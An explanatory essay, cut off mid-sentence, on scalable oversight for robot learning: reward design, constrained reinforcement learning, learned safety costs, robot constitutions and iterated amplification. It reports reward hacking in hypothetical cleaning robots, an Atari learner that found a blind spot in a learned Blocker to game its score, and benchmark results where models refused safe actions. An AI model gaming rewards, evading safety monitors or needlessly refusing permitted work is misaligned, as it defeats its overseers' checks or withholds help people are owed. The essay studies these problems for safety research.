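# Teaching robots which actions are acceptable when there are too many for a person to judge

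## Why a robot's actions outnumber what a person can judge

Many robots now learn physical tasks from data, whereas engineers once programmed each movement. These robots must also learn which ways of doing a task people will accept, and the natural way to teach them is to have someone watch and say what was good or bad. But a robot arm may take a new command every fiftieth of a second, and a person needs a few seconds to form an opinion, so there are too many actions for a person to judge each one.

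A household robot might take four minutes to clear the table after dinner. At 50 commands a second, that is 12,000 commands. If a person needed four seconds to judge each command, judging them all would take a little over 13 hours. The person could instead cut a video of the same four minutes into 160 clips of 1.5 seconds, watch them two at a time and pick the better of each pair. That would require 80 judgments, which would take a little over five minutes at four seconds each.

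These figures are illustrative and don't come from a real robot, but they are plausible. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the company Physical Intelligence that controls most of its robots at 50 commands a second. The paper's example prompt for peeling vegetables specifies a length of 8,000 commands, or 160 seconds at that rate. One of the model's tasks, putting dishes in one bin and rubbish in another, is much like the task above.

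The robot also has to practise on more than one table to learn. If it practises on a hundred, a person would need over 1,300 hours to judge every command, and almost nine hours to judge even the clips.

### Steps, runs and rewards

The robot's *policy* is the rule that turns what it senses into its next command. In the robots discussed here, the policy is a neural network that takes in camera images and joint positions and outputs numbers such as target angles for the joints. A *step* is one command. A *run* is everything the robot senses and does from the first plate to the last napkin (papers often say trajectory, rollout or episode), and a *segment* is any unbroken part of a run. If the gripper takes a second and a half to close on a wine glass, that is a segment of 75 steps. A *clip* is a segment that a person watches as video.

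Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, needs a number to improve on. That number is the *reward*, a score for each step. The table robot might get 1 when a plate lands in the tub, −5 when a glass breaks, and 0 the rest of the time. The sum of the rewards over a run or a segment is its *return*. Writing $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$, a run of $T$ steps has the return

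$$R = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T,$$

with $T$ = 12,000 in the example. The learning algorithm lets the policy try things, looks at the returns, and adjusts the network so that commands which tended to come before high returns become more likely.

A run with eleven plates in the tub and one broken glass has a return of 6, but that number does not identify which steps broke the glass. Working out how much each step contributed to a result is called *credit assignment*. It is difficult partly because a mistake can come well before the failure it causes. Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025) gives a real example from a robot that makes espresso. The robot struggles to insert the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee, because it grasped it at the wrong angle earlier. Similarly, the table robot might drop a glass because it took hold of a wet rim ten seconds, or 500 steps, before.

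### Why not write the reward by hand?

The easiest way to supply the reward is for an engineer to write a formula, but for housework the formula often rewards the wrong behaviour. If the table robot earns a point for every object that leaves the tabletop, the fastest policy is to sweep everything onto the floor. If it earns points whenever its camera shows no dishes, it can cover the dishes with the tablecloth or point the camera at the wall.

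Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, worked through cases of this kind with an imaginary cleaning robot. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its way, because the reward formula gives the vase no value. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but would have to think in advance of everything else in the home that needs one. Other formulas fail because they measure a stand-in for the goal. A robot normally uses more bleach when it cleans more, so a designer might reward it for the amount of bleach it uses. The robot could then earn its reward by pouring bleach down the drain.

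A person who watched any of these runs would see at once that something had gone wrong. But using that person's judgement as the reward, instead of the formula, would again take the 13 hours.

### The 2016 statement of the problem

Amodei and colleagues called this problem *scalable oversight* ("scalable supervision" in their abstract). A designer may know the right objective, or at least know whom to ask, but not be able to check it often enough during training. Their example of a right objective was how happy a user would be with the cleaning after spending a few hours looking at the result in detail. Nobody can spend that long on every training example, so designers rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. These checks have the same weaknesses as the hand-written formulas.

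Their main proposal was *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*, in which the learner sees its reward on only a small fraction of steps or runs, though its performance on all of them still counts. The learner could ignore the unjudged runs, but Amodei and colleagues expected that to be very slow and took it as the baseline to beat. One way to use the unjudged runs is to train a second model on the judged ones to predict the reward a person would have given, then use its predictions in place of the missing rewards. A model like this, trained on human judgements to score steps, segments or runs, is a *reward model*. For the table robot, a person would judge a few minutes of behaviour and the reward model would score the other hundred tables.

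In the variant they found most interesting, the learner also chooses what to ask about. The table robot might ask a person to judge a glass near the table's edge but not a tenth fork. They also suggested hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a top level makes a few large decisions and only that level needs the person's reward.

These were proposals, and the first experiment they suggested was on simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, with the reward visible on a random 10% of runs. They also pointed out that a learned reward can be wrong in places, and a policy searching hard for high scores may find those places. This weakness matters for everything built on reward models.

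### Too many judgements, or too hard a judgement

"Scalable oversight" refers to two problems. In the first, a person could judge any one piece of behaviour correctly given some time, but there are far too many pieces. In the second, the person cannot judge even one piece correctly. The essay *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that discussions of powerful AI focus on the second problem and neglect the first, which it considers the more central use of scalable oversight techniques. According to the essay, a project has to decide how much human labour to spend on each action, and that amount determines how subtle a fault the overseers will catch. The two problems become the same in the extreme case, where an action is so subtle that checking it would use up the project's whole budget.

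When a robot clears a table, the difficulty is mostly the number of actions to judge. Anyone can tell from a clip whether the robot dropped a fork, but some actions are harder to judge. Video may not show whether the gripper squeezed the stem of a wine glass nearly hard enough to snap it. Watching the clip again wouldn't help, but a reading from a force sensor would. Whether a scrap of paper beside a plate is rubbish or somebody's phone number depends on facts the video doesn't show. Amodei and colleagues made a similar point about stray candy wrappers and stray cellphones, where the check is to ask people whether they have lost anything.

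A reward model helps when there are too many actions for people to judge, but not when people systematically judge them wrongly. It is trained on a small number of human verdicts and then used to score a large amount of behaviour, so it reproduces any systematic errors in those verdicts.

The two are also less separate for robots than the essay suggests. A commenter on the essay asked how anyone could understand a single left turn by a maze-solving system apart from its plan for the whole maze. One reply was that it is probably enough to judge where the system ends up and how efficient its path was, since nobody cares about the particular turns. A robot's step is harder to judge than the left turn. It is a set of target angles that holds for a fiftieth of a second, and it may look the same whether the arm is about to set a glass down or knock it over. The 13 hours in the example is therefore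 too optimistic in one way, because it assumes that a person can judge each of the 12,000 steps, when most of the verdicts would be guesses. The person also can't judge only the cleared table, as the reply suggested for the maze, because some of what matters, such as a plate swung close to somebody's face, leaves no trace in the result.

Amodei and colleagues also noted that a robot may need to act too fast for a person to check a risky action beforehand. The essay likewise distinguishes oversight that produces too few verdicts from oversight that produces them too late. A person can judge a recording afterward, but by then it is too late to stop a tipping glass from falling.

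### Action chunks

The policies in question are now mostly *vision-language-action models*, which *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) describes as the leading approach for handling objects. Developers start from a model that has learned from images and text on the web, and train it further to output motor commands. These models usually produce their commands in short batches, or *action chunks*. From one look at the scene at step $t$, the model predicts the next $H$ commands together:

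$$A_t = [a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+H-1}].$$

In chunking, a model predicts several actions at once, and the robot carries out some or all of them before the model receives a new observation. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, reports that chunking is standard in recent models that handle objects, while most navigation models still predict one step at a time.

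Such models output commands in chunks, several per pass, mainly for speed. According to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), one pass takes 50 to 300 milliseconds, but the joint motors need a new target every 20 milliseconds or faster. With one command per pass, the arm would spend most of its time waiting. Chunking also means fewer decisions per run, so small errors have fewer chances to compound.

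Physical Intelligence uses chunks of 50 commands, equal to one second of movement. In π0.7 the robot executes only the first 15 or 25 of these before it switches to a newly predicted chunk. Run this way, the table robot would get through 480 to 800 chunks in its four minutes, and a person who took four seconds to judge each one would need between half an hour and an hour. But a person may have nothing to say about a single chunk, because half a second of an arm moving toward a glass has no result yet. This is so even though *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) describes chunks as coherent segments of behaviour. They are coherent in the sense that the model plans the commands in a chunk together, from the same observation of the scene.

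The way engineers choose chunk length also counts against the idea. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, tested how many commands to predict and how many to execute when objects move. Predicting about one second ahead gave the most successes in simulation. On the same conveyor-belt task, the best number to execute was 5 for one saved version of their policy and 15 for another, because the second version barely moved at the start of each chunk and needed time to get going. There is no reason to think a person would divide the task differently for the two versions. Chunks may not even be necessary. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) reports matching their performance without explicit chunking, in simulation and on real robots.

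One can try to bring the two kinds of unit closer together. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *PACE* that a fixed execution length can interrupt a coherent movement, and that arms tend to slow down around events such as a grasp or a release. Their method looks for such a slow point in each predicted chunk and stops there to take a new observation. In one shoe-placing run, the executed pieces ranged from 14 to 37 steps. Across 50 simulated tasks, the average success rate was 64.2%, compared with 57.8% for the best single fixed length. Pieces that end at a grasp or a release are plausibly easier for a person to judge as well, but success rates don't measure that.

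Chunks do matter to a judge in one respect, because the policy gets no new observations while a chunk executes, as *Neuro Inspired Robotics* points out. If a plate starts to slide just after the table robot's latest observation, the policy has already chosen the next several commands. A person who marks those steps as a mistake is blaming a decision made before the slide began.

The people who label data for π0.7 score whole runs rather than individual chunks, giving each run a quality score from 1 to 5. They also coarsely mark the segments in which the robot made a mistake, such as failing to grasp an object.

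## What makes a sequence of actions unacceptable

The quality scores that people give to runs for π0.7 rank one run above another, but they don't show whether the person would let the robot do either of them again. A run is *acceptable* if it breaks no limit that the person would enforce, whereas its *quality* is a matter of degree. If the table robot takes ten minutes instead of four, the run is worse but still acceptable. If it presses a hot casserole dish against a guest's arm, the run is unacceptable however clean the table ends up.

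*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) draws the same distinction for a car learning to drive. People can tolerate slow driving while the car learns, but hitting a pedestrian is unacceptable from the start of training. The paper calls such actions *catastrophic* and leaves the human overseer to decide which actions qualify.

### Why a summed reward confuses them

The return is the sum of the rewards in a run, so good work can outweigh harm. Suppose the table robot gets 1 for each plate it puts in the tub and −5 for burning a guest. A run with fourteen plates and one burn has a return of 9. A slow run with six plates and no harm has a return of 6, so the learning algorithm will favour the run with the burn.

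A penalty of 100 would reverse the order of these two runs, but enough extra plates could still outweigh a burn. A faster way of moving might clear two more plates per run and burn somebody once in a hundred runs. On average it would gain 2 points per run and lose 1, so the algorithm would adopt it. The engineer can keep raising the penalty, but if every movement near a guest carries some tiny risk, a large enough penalty makes standing still the best policy.

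Success rates also don't measure whether a robot acted safely. A robot can put a moka pot on the burner, as the task requires, and hit something else on the way. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports results from SafeVLA-Bench, in which Fan and colleagues checked simulated runs against formal safety rules. Tabletop policies that succeeded more than 90% of the time were unsafe in 18–28% of runs. In RoboCasa's simulated household tasks, 38–56% of the *successful* runs broke at least one rule.

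### Setting a limit instead of a price

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps two sets of books. Each step has a reward $r_t$ and also a *cost* $c_t$, which is zero for harmless steps, and the person sets a budget $b$ for the total cost. The algorithm then looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t c_t\right] \le b,$$

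where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the runs that the policy produces. If a burn costs 1 and $b$ is 0.01, the policy may burn somebody at most once per hundred runs on average, and no number of plates will buy a second burn.

In practice, many algorithms still subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward, but they adjust the multiple during training, raising it while the policy is over budget and lowering it while the policy is under. The policy can end up over budget anyway. In *TraCeS*, Low, Gong and Kumar (2025) ran a standard algorithm of this type, with full knowledge of the cost, on eight simulated tasks with a budget of 25. Its average cost ended above 25 on three of them.

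Because the formula limits the average cost, nine runs with no cost and one with a cost of 10 satisfy a budget of 1 just as well as ten runs with a cost of 1 each. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) therefore defines safety separately for runs and policies. A run is unsafe if its total cost exceeds the budget, while a policy is safe if its expected cost stays within the budget, so a safe policy can still produce unsafe runs. Low and colleagues instead set a minimum share of runs that must be acceptable, which is closer to what a person judging runs can check.

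### A moment, an accumulation, or the wrong order

The formula assumes that somebody can assign a cost to each step. How easy that is depends on what makes the behaviour unacceptable.

Some violations happen in a single moment. If the robot's arm strikes a guest, a force sensor reading from that one step is enough to detect it, and a person could see it in a one-second clip. This is true even if the mistake that led to the blow came earlier in the run.

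In other sequences, the harm accumulates. Suppose the table robot pushes a wine glass three millimetres toward the edge each time it reaches past. After twenty reaches, the glass has moved six centimetres and falls. No one would forbid any single nudge, and someone who saw only the last clip would probably blame the last nudge. A person can see the drift only in a segment that contains enough of the reaches, and if these are spread over three minutes, that segment is most of the run. A summed cost suits this case well because each millimetre can add a little to the total and the budget can be the distance to the edge. But the right budget depends on where the glass started. Low and colleagues give a similar example from driving, where leaving the lane for a few seconds may be acceptable at low speed to avoid an obstacle but unacceptable at high speed on a clear road.

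Actions are harder to judge when their acceptability depends on order and context. Suppose the table robot wipes a spill off the floor with a cloth, then wipes a plate with the same cloth two minutes later. Wiping the plate first would have been fine, but a clip of the robot wiping the plate looks the same in both cases. A judge needs to see the whole run, or at least a record of where the cloth has been. With such a record, one step would be enough to judge, because a cost function could penalise touching a plate with a cloth marked dirty. The usual cost function looks only at the current state and action. This works if the state includes everything relevant, but a camera image of a cloth often doesn't.

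Whether a sequence of actions is acceptable sometimes depends on a fact outside the sequence. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an instruction to grasp a chainsaw and cut the leg of a table. Following it might be desirable for a construction robot demolishing a wooden structure, but not for a robot butler clearing the dining table.

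Engineers can write rules about order in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements such as "once the cloth has touched the floor, it must not touch a plate until the cloth has been washed". A program called a monitor can check these rules while the robot runs. According to *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026), such monitors intercept explicit hazards well but halt the task in doing so. They also work less well in homes, where the instruction sounds harmless and the danger arises from changes in the scene.

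### How small risks add up over a run

Even a policy that rarely does anything wrong has many opportunities to do so. If each step has an independent chance $p$ of breaking a limit, the chance of at least one violation in $T$ steps is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^T.$$

For the table robot, with $p$ = 1/10,000 and $T$ = 12,000, this gives $1 - 0.9999^{12000} \approx 0.70$. A policy that is right at 99.99% of steps would therefore produce an unacceptable run about 70% of the time. Reducing that to 1% of runs would require the chance of a violation at each step to be about 1 in 1.2 million.

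Real violations are unlikely to be independent. The robot carries out several commands from each action chunk before it looks again, so one bad decision can make all of them violations. Suppose one chunk in 10,000 is bad and every step in it is a violation. The rate per step is still 1 in 10,000, but the run has only 480 to 800 chunks, so it has a 5–8% chance of containing a bad one. Dependence can also make an unacceptable run more likely. A policy that bumps the same chair once or twice in every run could have the same rate per step, but all of its runs would be unacceptable.

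So the rate per step says little about runs unless one also knows how violations cluster. A formula that holds in every case is

$$P = 1 - \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 - h_t),$$

where $h_t$ is the chance that the first violation happens at step $t$, given everything in the run so far. This chance will be close to zero while the arm waits and much higher while it lifts a wet glass. If violations cluster in this way, a person can spend most of their attention on the lifts. The same clustering makes testing less reassuring, because a policy that always mishandles stemmed glasses could pass on a hundred tables that had none.

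### Blocking actions and learning to copy the blocks

Saunders and colleagues tried the most direct way to teach a learner these limits from human judgments, in Atari video games. A person watched every frame of a slowed-down game and saw the action the learner was about to take. If the action was catastrophic, the person blocked it, a safe action replaced it, and the learner received a penalty. After about four and a half hours, the researchers trained an image classifier, called the *Blocker*, to copy the person's decisions. It then took over while the game ran at full speed.

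The researchers chose what counted as a catastrophe in each game: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, and the learners still became good at the games. In Road Runner, it reduced deaths from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, a factor of 50.

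An earlier version of the Road Runner Blocker had failed. The learner could score more points by getting past the Blocker, because a player who dies at the right moment repeats part of the first level. After 16 million frames, the learner found a spot in the top right corner of the screen where the Blocker did not detect the danger, and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker was a learned limit, and Amodei and colleagues had warned of the same weakness in learned rewards. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

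The researchers also tested whether penalties alone would prevent catastrophes. In Pong and Road Runner, they stopped blocking catastrophic actions and set the penalty for them higher than anything the learner could earn in a game. The learner kept causing catastrophes at a low rate. In Pong, this happened because it forgot how bad the mistake was and had to repeat it from time to time to relearn. When the researchers switched off learning and made the policy always take its most likely action, it stopped attempting catastrophic actions.

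The labour is what makes this hard to extend. Saunders and colleagues estimated the person's time as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time to judge one observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations per catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophes that the classifier needs to see. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which comes to a little over four hours. But $\rho$ was low only because a beginner makes the mistake constantly. Once the learner had improved, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000, and collecting the same 120 examples from a learner that good would have taken 110 days.

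If a person takes four seconds to judge each step and the table robot commits one violation in every 10,000 steps, finding 120 examples of violations would take about 1,330 hours, the same time as judging every step on a hundred tables. The safer the policy is, the more steps the person has to judge to find each new violation.

The games were also easier than a dining room in two ways. A player could avoid every catastrophe just before it happened, so the person needed no foresight. And the Blocker received only the current image and the proposed action, which was enough for it to learn to stop a blow but would not let it distinguish a clean cloth from one that had wiped the floor.

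### Learning the cost from safe and unsafe labels

The alternative is to label behaviour after it has happened. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) show an evaluator a run, and the evaluator marks each segment unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it. From these labels the method learns a cost of 0 or 1 for each step. A constrained algorithm then trains the policy to keep its total cost within a budget known in advance.

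A label on a segment doesn't identify the unsafe step. The natural model multiplies the chances that the individual steps are safe, as in the compounding formula, and fits the product to the labels. For long segments, the product can be so close to zero that training is unstable. If the model gave every step a 99% chance of being safe, the product over 12,000 steps would be less than $10^{-52}$. Chirra and colleagues instead give every step the label of its segment and train an ordinary classifier on single steps. An unsafe step is always labeled "unsafe", while a safe step can get either label, depending on whether its segment contains an unsafe step. The classifier predicts the label that similar steps received most often.

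This errs toward caution. If the table robot's arm passes over a glass in ten segments, and six of them happen to include a breakage elsewhere, the classifier will label passing over a glass as unsafe. More data or shorter segments reduce the problem, but only one-step segments are guaranteed to remove it.

To save labels, the method asks the evaluator only about runs that contain situations unlike those already judged. In a comparison of ways to choose runs, this one took about 1,950 queries on average. Chirra and colleagues report that their method reached about 80% of the performance of the best run with a known cost in seven of eleven simulated tasks. In one task, a simulated runner had to stay under a speed limit. The method achieved a return of 2,113, compared with 2,787 when the cost was known, and broke the limit on 0.06% of steps.

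Two things weaken these results. A script with access to the true cost supplied all the labels, so nobody knows how the method copes with human mistakes. The evaluator also had to label single steps in the driving tasks and the tasks with small obstacles. Contact with a small obstacle is too brief to locate from the label on a long segment, and an untrained driving policy is so dangerous that every long segment would be labelled unsafe. The benchmark's measure of safety is also lenient for long runs. Where the budget was zero, Chirra and colleagues counted violations as a share of steps and treated all rates below 1% as equally safe, although 1% of the table robot's 12,000 steps would be 120 violations.

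Low and colleagues drop the assumption that the budget is known. A person accepts or rejects a run, or the run up to some checkpoint, and their *TraCeS* method learns both what counts against it and how much is too much. It estimates the chance that a run has broken no limit yet as a product with one factor per step:

$$P(\text{no violation by } T) = \hat{P}_1 \times \hat{P}_2 \times \dots \times \hat{P}_T, \qquad 0 \le \hat{P}_t \le 1.$$

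A factor near 1 means that the step added little evidence of a violation, and a factor near 0 marks a step where things probably went wrong. Unlike in the 2024 method, each factor depends on a running summary of everything so far. In principle, the same wipe of a plate could get a factor near 1 with a clean cloth and near 0 with a dirty one. The cost of each step is the negative logarithm of its factor, because logarithms turn the product of the factors into the sum that constrained algorithms need. If the person wants at least 90% of runs to be acceptable, the budget is $-\log 0.9$, or about 0.105.

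TraCeS kept the average cost below the hidden limit of 25 on all eight simulated tasks already mentioned, using between about 2,700 and 5,800 labelled runs per task. Caution again lowered the return, which was 2,373 on the speed-limited runner, compared with 3,008 for an algorithm that was given the cost. If each label meant watching four minutes of table clearing, the labelling would take between 180 and 390 hours. That is far less work than judging every step, but still a lot for one household task, and the simulated tasks were simpler than clearing a table.

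Almost all of these labels also came from a script. In one small study, a person labelled a hundred runs of the simulated runner for each trial, and TraCeS produced more acceptable runs than the 2024 method. But the person only had to say whether the runner fell within 150 steps, which is easy to see. TraCeS also assumes that a violation is permanent, which is right for a burn but less so for a spill that the robot mops up.

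Other recent work asks people to compare segments. Comparisons rank segments by safety but don't show which are unacceptable. If the robot hits someone in both segments, one can still be safer than the other. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) makes the related point that an unknown constraint has two parts, the cost function and the threshold. *Certified Safety Curation* combines segment comparisons with safe-or-unsafe labels on a sample of whole runs, and uses the labels only to calibrate the threshold. There too, the benchmark's own cost function provides the judgments in place of a person.

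### Writing the limits down

People can also state limits in words, which requires no labels for the rules they think of. Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied *robot constitutions*, lists of rules in ordinary language that go into the prompt of the model directing the robot. The model then checks whether an instruction violates them. Since nobody can foresee every hazard, the researchers generated rules from data. Starting with a photograph of an ordinary home or office, a model proposed a dangerous change, such as adding a small child next to the robot. An image generator made the change, and the model wrote instructions for the new scene and rules against the bad ones. Amending rules in response to difficult cases raised one constitution's agreement with people from 68.7% to 80.6%.

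The best constitution agreed with people on 84.3% of cases in ASIMOV, the set of tests released with it, and beat both constitutions written by people and no constitution at all. The full collection has 2.9 million instructions, nearly all for training, but only 1,140 human labels. The tests also judge instructions, such as leaving the kitchen with the stove on. A constitution can forbid such an instruction, but it doesn't directly control how the robot's arm moves when carrying out a permitted one.

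The second version, ASIMOV-2.0, comes closer to covering movement. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents 319 written scenarios based on hospital injury reports, 287 generated videos of five to ten seconds in which a situation may turn dangerous, and 164 images paired with a physical limit of the robot, such as the weight it can lift. The strongest models of September 2025 named the likely injury in the written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. The best score for judging how an action would change the risk was 74%. Accuracy was lower on video than on text, by 40 percentage points for GPT-5 and 27 for Claude Opus 4.1. When asked to point at objects within the robot's limits, models pointed at one outside them in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

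One of the video questions was about the last moment when a robot could have stepped in to prevent the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were off by 0.75 seconds on average, which is about 37 steps for the table robot. Even this error was measured on the clearer cases, because Jindal and colleagues removed videos where the five human raters disagreed substantially about the time.

Google DeepMind introduced the latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, in July 2026. According to Parada (2026) in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, the benchmark tests whether a supervising model refuses unsafe requests, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when unsure. The announcement gives no scores for it. Google claims in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that, by its own assessment, the new supervising model improves significantly on tests of following safety instructions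 and noticing people nearby.

*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) independently tested current models on 1,092 tasks with a single image and 540 with a sequence of two to eight frames. In each task, the model must identify the risk, choose a response such as going ahead, refusing, adding a precaution or calling a person, and propose a workable next action. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, getting everything right in 56.1% of the single-image tasks and 61.5% of the sequences. The scenes are synthetic, and a model graded the explanations and actions, although the best of the candidate graders agreed with human experts on about 93% of responses.

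Most of the errors were overly cautious. When a scene called for a precaution, a question, a refusal or human help, Claude Opus 5.5 went ahead anyway in fewer than 5% of cases. When it should have gone ahead, it chose something else 49.2% of the time with single images and 42.1% with sequences. Cui and colleagues also trained two small models on 40,000 examples of safe decisions. On the sequences, neither model ever went ahead where it should have intervened, but both held back in 71.9% of the cases where going ahead was safe.

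## The argument for judging behaviour piece by piece

Written rules and learned costs cover the limits that somebody thought of or labelled. For everything else, a person has to look at what the robot did, and nobody can look closely at all of it. Most methods therefore ask people about parts of the behaviour. The reasoning behind this has four premises:

1. A person can judge each piece reliably.
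2. A person can judge each piece without the rest.
3. The verdict on the whole follows from the verdicts on the pieces.
4. The pieces show everything that matters.

If all four premises hold, judging the pieces is enough to supervise the whole. For a moving robot, each premise fails some of the time, so the important questions are how often it fails and what fixing it would require.

Behaviour can be judged in pieces other than stretches of time. Two general proposals from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people want, rely on versions of this argument. One has a person rate single actions, and the other splits up the question the person has to answer.

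### Rating actions instead of outcomes

An *approval-directed agent* estimates how highly an overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. A goal-directed agent would instead take whichever action best served its goal, whether or not anyone could see why. The overseer should still rate an action higher if they expect it to turn out better, but benefits they can't foresee don't raise its rating.

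Arbital's *Act based agents*, which groups this idea with similar ones, describes that limit as both their main drawback and the source of their safety. The agent has only as much foresight as its user, but small errors in its model of the user do little damage, because even a crude model includes the fact that people don't approve of being killed. On Arbital's account, it also seems fine if a person needs days to evaluate a decision that the machine makes in seconds.

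Suppose the table robot has to carry a hot casserole dish past a guest. It can reach over the guest's shoulder, or go around the table and take ten seconds longer. It estimates a 1% chance that the dish will slip on the short route, and it expects that the overseer, given hours to think, would know whether the dish was going to slip. If the overseer gives 1 to whichever action is really best and 0 to the other, the short route has an expected rating of 0.99 and the detour 0.01, so the robot reaches over the guest. If the overseer instead gives 1 to a safe shortcut, 0.9 to the detour and −1,000 to a burn, the short route is worth

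$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-1000) = -9.01,$$

and the robot goes around. The ratings have to reflect how bad a mistake would be, which means the overseer is again putting a price on harm.

Approval also stops making sense for very small decisions. A computer program moves a number from one register to another because that is its next instruction, and working out whether anybody would approve would take many more such moves. Much the same is true of a single motor command. Somebody has to choose how large an "action" is, because the idea of judging actions by approval doesn't specify a size. Arbital gives the example of chess, where a person can have a preference about a move, the bishop it might lose, winning the game, or what people will think of the winner. It leaves open at which of these scales a machine can learn the preferences and at which mistakes are harmless.

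David Lindner describes a more recent version in an interview with Filan (2025). In his method, developers train the agent to pursue only short-term reward and rely on the people giving feedback to consider longer-term consequences. The agent still gets a reward for a good long-term plan, but only if the person judging it understands the plan.

### Dividing the question instead of the motion

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed *iterated amplification* in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, for questions too hard for a person to answer alone. The person breaks the question into easier ones, gives those to copies of a model, and combines the answers. The model then trains on the combined answers until it can produce them directly. At first the model answers at random, but the person can answer the simplest questions without it. Once the model has learned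 those, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, and the process repeats.

The method divides the judge's question but keeps the robot's motion whole, which affects the faults a judge can find. Suppose a robot wipes the floor with a cloth and, two minutes later, wipes a plate with the same cloth. If the motion is divided into 160 clips, a person who sees them separately will approve every one and miss the fault.

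The person divides "Did the robot do anything unhygienic?" into smaller questions. They ask what touched the floor (the cloth), whether the robot washed it afterward (it didn't), and what the cloth touched next (a plate). Each question has a short factual answer, and together the answers show the fault. The person follows the cloth through the run and skips the two minutes when it lay on the counter.

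Christiano and colleagues describe this use of the method for text. A person can answer a question that depends on a hundred-page design document without reading it all, by looking up small parts as needed. A recording of a run is a similar kind of document. The model can also process a document once and then answer many questions about it, which made training about ten times faster in their experiments.

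OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) states that the method assumes a person can identify clear smaller components of a task and can do very small instances of it. The first assumption is the weak point in the cloth example, because the person has to think of asking about the floor. If nobody asks, the fault will go unnoticed even though the answers to the other questions are correct.

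The evidence comes from five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. A hand-written algorithm divided the questions in place of a person. Teaching a model to divide them took tens of thousands of examples, while ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions. This supports the claim that dividing a problem can be much easier to learn than solving it. But Christiano and colleagues say the experiments don't show whether people can divide real tasks. None of the problems involved video or movement.

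### Can a person judge each piece?

A piece of movement can be too small to judge. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which popularised asking people to compare clips, used simulated robots whose standard reward formulas penalise large torques, the turning forces at the joints. It removed those penalties because a person watching can't see torques, so a formula that included them would not represent what the person preferred. This made sense for an experiment about learning from viewers. When a real arm works at a table, though, torque affects how hard it presses on a guest's wrist, and the guest has a strong preference about that.

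The robots learned much less well when people saw single frames instead of clips of one to two seconds. A piece of movement must therefore be far longer than one command to be useful.

Even with clips of a sensible length, a person has to judge each one very accurately. Suppose they judge each clip correctly 99% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and a run passes only if all 160 of its clips pass. A faultless run would then pass with probability $0.99^{160} \approx 0.20$, so the person would reject about four out of five faultless runs.

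This is less serious than it looks, because a good run produces only 1.6 false alarms on average and rechecking those clips takes a few seconds. Missed faults are harder to correct, since nobody rechecks a clip that passed. Most people would probably accept a reviewer who misses 1% of faults at random. But rechecking doesn't help if the reviewer misses the same kind of fault every time, as they would with torque.

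### Can a person judge a piece without the rest?

A person can use a book's chapters to start dividing up a question about it, but movement has no such divisions. When the table robot picks up a glass, the fingers start closing before the arm has stopped, and the angle of the grasp depends on how the arm approached, so there is no boundary between the reach and the grasp.

Regular cuts will therefore often fall in the middle of an action. If an action lasts $d$ seconds and the clips are $L$ seconds long, with $d$ no greater than $L$, a cut falls inside the action with probability $d/L$. The robot takes 1.5 seconds to close its gripper on a wine glass, so cutting the run every 1.5 seconds will almost always split the grasp between two clips. With six-second clips the chance falls to 25%, but each verdict then has to cover more behaviour.

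A complete action can also be impossible to judge alone. When the espresso robot held the portafilter at the wrong angle, the grasp would have looked competent in a clip of its own, and the mistake would have shown only as a clumsy insertion in a later clip. A similar problem may explain a result in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, where the learner never got past the first level of the game Qbert with real human feedback. The paper suggests that short clips of Qbert may be confusing and hard to evaluate.

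The person could also be shown what happened before each clip, but this would add a lot of viewing time. For the table robot, ten seconds of lead-in would be enough to show the wet rim that made a glass slip, but it would turn four minutes of clips into about half an hour of viewing. To connect the floor to the plate, each clip would need two minutes of lead-in, which would bring the total to about four hours. Watching the whole run once would be much quicker than that.

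Another reply is to add the history to the state, meaning the information from which the reward model scores each step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* did this on a small scale for Atari games, where the reward depended on the last four observations. It notes that in general the reward could depend on the whole sequence, with a recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of what it has seen, as the reward model. In symbols, the score changes from

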